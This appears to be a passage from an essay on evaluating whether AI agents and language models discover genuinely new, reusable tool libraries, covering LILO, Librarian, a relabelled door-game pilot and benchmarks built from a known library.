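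The test doesn't show where the structure came from. One of LILO's text-editing functions, `vowel_regex`, matches the letters a, e, i, o and u. A search without a language model might have to consider about 12 million (26⁵) combinations of letters to find it, but Codex had already learned the vowels in training. Grand and colleagues attribute the model's large advantage over DreamCoder in text editing mainly to this prior knowledge. An evaluator could therefore credit LILO with saving a useful function, but not with inventing it.

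Useful structure also doesn't guarantee that a language model will do better with it. Without the added search, Codex solved an average of 76.1% of the text-editing tasks with no library and 53.2% with Stitch's functions, which had names such as `fn_42`. (The paper's text gives a drop of 30.6 points, which compares the best runs instead of the averages.) Meaningful function names raised the score to 62.9%, still below the score without a library. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the model can't tell what a function is for, even if the function divides the problems well.

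When LILO could use both the model and the search, it solved 77.1% of text-editing tasks, while the same combination without a library solved 76.6%. The library appeared to help more in drawing, where LILO solved 49.0% of tasks with it and the combination without it solved 37.8%, but LILO's results varied widely between runs. The frozen-library test can therefore reveal structure that makes little difference once a capable model is solving the tasks.

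#### Librarian

DreamCoder and LILO work with small programs in specialized languages. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, apply the same idea to ordinary Python. Their method, Librarian, has a language model propose several ways of rewriting a group of programs around shared functions. It rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps the one with the shortest description:

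−log p(*L*) + Σ −log p(ρ′ | *L*),

where *L* is the library, ρ′ is a rewritten program and p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

On collections of 30 competition programs, Librarian reduced this description length by 47%, counting the library itself. The token count fell by 34%, and the share of tests passed rose by about 6 points, to 90.7%. Programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used in only one program. A library can therefore compress a collection well even when many of its functions aren't shared between programs.

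These figures describe the programs that Librarian used to make its libraries, so they don't show whether a library will help with new programs. To test this, Kovačič and colleagues modified REGAL, an earlier system that also makes libraries by rewriting programs. They generated five candidate libraries, kept the one with the shortest description, and tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on held-out tasks. Success rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on date tasks. This supports using compression to choose between libraries, though the tasks were very simple. Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not correlate with reuse.

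Description length also favours familiar code when a language model supplies the probabilities. Code to which the model assigns high probability has a short description, so a copy of a well-known design can score better than an equally short but unfamiliar one. Kovačič and colleagues want this preference because the shortest code is often unreadable. In a small study, their measure agreed with human judgments of quality better than token count or cyclomatic complexity did. The four judges did not know the scores, but they were co-authors of the paper. The preference is a problem for an evaluator interested in novelty. Counting tokens or the parts of a syntax tree avoids it, but these counts, like description length, can't show where the code came from.

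Coding agents did much worse when Kovačič and colleagues asked them to combine whole repositories. In the listed results, the description length grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original, often while all tests passed. Some agents wrote a library, imported it and rewrote its functions instead of calling them. These agents ran on models from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why passing tests is not enough to demonstrate a good decomposition.

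### Removing familiar names

A model may recognise a problem from its wording and recall a tool that solves it. An evaluator can make this harder by giving the important objects random names. The benchmark by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy uses invented file formats for a similar reason.

Klein-Seetharaman (2026), in *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions*, tests this in a game where an agent has to open eight locked doors within 36 actions. It can examine something, combine two things or use a key on a door. There are two ways to win:

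- **Collect keys:** examining a door gives the agent the key to a random door. Keys can repeat, so collecting all eight takes a while.
- **Build a machine:** examining a door also gives the agent a part. There are three types of part and one correct pair, which combines into a machine that produces the key to any chosen door.

With *n* doors, collecting and using the keys takes an average of

*n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) + *n*

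actions, or about 30 for eight doors. With the machine, the minimum is about 2*n* + 1, or 17. The machine saves actions on average if there are at least three doors, and 36 actions leave plenty of room for mistakes.

Before each game, the harness gives the parts and the machine new random names. Doors and keys keep their ordinary names, so the slower route remains obvious. Klein-Seetharaman ran five models on the same eight games:

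| Model | Built the machine | Opened all doors | Actions that made no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 29% |

Every model that built the machine used it, but often too inefficiently to finish in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro built it in seven games and won only three. Agents wasted actions by trying combinations that did nothing and asking the machine for a key they already had. The number of machines built would be a poor measure by itself, because an agent that tries pairs at random will eventually find the right one.

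Klein-Seetharaman takes this as evidence that noticing a possible tool, building it and using it well are separate abilities. The gap between building tools and winning games supports at least the distinction between building and using. Eight games are too few to rank the models, and the paper calls the experiment a pilot.

The results are less informative about new decompositions. The game already contains the machine and its recipe, so the agent has to discover a tool, not design one. Random names also don't hide the common game idea of combining parts into a useful object. Without a version of the same games with ordinary names, it is impossible to tell how much the relabelling affected the models.

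An evaluator could use the same method with the invented spreadsheet agent by preparing two versions of the task set, one with ordinary months and one with an invented calendar that has 13 periods and its own date format. The agent makes a separate library for each version, because tools for ordinary months would fail with the other calendar. The evaluator compares how much each library helps on held-out questions. If the benefit disappears with the invented calendar, the agent probably relied on familiar date code. If it remains, the agent can at least adapt its method to rules it has not seen.

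### Tasks built from a known library

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend artificial tasks built from a library that the evaluator knows. Evaluators can also use these tasks to measure how much of the possible benefit an agent's own library provides.

Suppose an evaluator writes six functions that carry out unfamiliar operations on tables, and builds each task from two of them. There are 15 possible pairs. The agent works on tasks from 10 pairs and then attempts held-out tasks from the other five, so it has seen every function but not these combinations. The evaluator can compare three versions of the agent, with invented results:

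| Library available for the held-out tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The agent's own | 55% |
| The evaluator's six functions | 70% |

The agent's library adds 15 points, compared with 30 for the evaluator's library. The evaluator can also run the created tools on hidden inputs to see how many of the six functions they reproduce. If the tools reproduce four but the agent rarely uses them, the problem is more likely to be retrieval than tool creation.

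An agent shouldn't have to recreate the evaluator's exact functions, because a library with different functions may be equally good. For example, an agent that creates `fold` can use it to do the work of `map` and `filter`. The functions that generated the tasks also may not form the best library. If two of them always occur together, one combined function would make the solutions shorter. The length and accuracy of solutions to held-out tasks are therefore better main measures than the number of functions recovered.

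The closest published example seems to be *BabyTheorist* (2026). It gives a system a stream of unlabelled, ungrouped observations generated by hidden programs. The benchmark's designers control which pieces of program recur and how often. The programs become more complex with each level. In some tests, the system attempts a level before seeing any of that level's training observations, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. This comes close to what Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose, but the benchmark tests how well a system explains observations and was not designed for agents that save and call tools.

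MiniCode, the benchmark that Kovačič and colleagues built to test Librarian and coding agents, also includes artificial collections of repositories with shared structure. A language model describes a library, proposes different uses for it, and then writes a separate repository for each use. The repositories are therefore likely to have something in common, but the library exists only as a description, so there is no reference code to compare with an agent's library. Because a language model generated the projects, they may also resemble common public code.

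The order of the tasks can affect what an agent learns. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), the agent works through groups of similar environments arranged by difficulty, and some experiments use a shuffled order. A test set with a known library should also be run in shuffled order, because an agent that finds the shared parts only when the tasks are arranged helpfully may not find them in real use.

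### When a recombination deserves credit

A developer can reasonably object that novelty is too high a standard. Mathematicians and programmers also build on known results, and choosing which combination to name is often the hard part. A tool can be useful even if its definition is short or its parts are familiar. DreamCoder's function for the *n*th largest number is a recombination, and it made sorting a list practical. LILO's `vowel_regex` is only a list of five letters, but it is the part that many text-editing tasks share.

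The objection is strongest when the developer claims only that the tools are useful. A gain from the tools doesn't justify a claim that the agent worked out a new method, because recalled code can produce the same gain. When a stronger model's tools help a weaker one, for example, they may simply pass on something the stronger model learned in training. The distinction matters in a field with little public code, where the agent would have less to recall.

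In the invented example, `total_for_month` passes the compression test if at least two held-out questions need it, but most coding models could write it on request. A better candidate for a decomposition would be a pair of functions, one that selects rows by any set of conditions and one that adds, counts or compares the values in a chosen column. The agent could then answer a question about the largest refund in Leeds with two calls, even if it had never seen a question about refunds. This way of dividing up spreadsheet questions would be useful and new to the agent, but not new relative to existing code, because SQL, the standard language for querying databases, already separates selecting rows from summarizing them.
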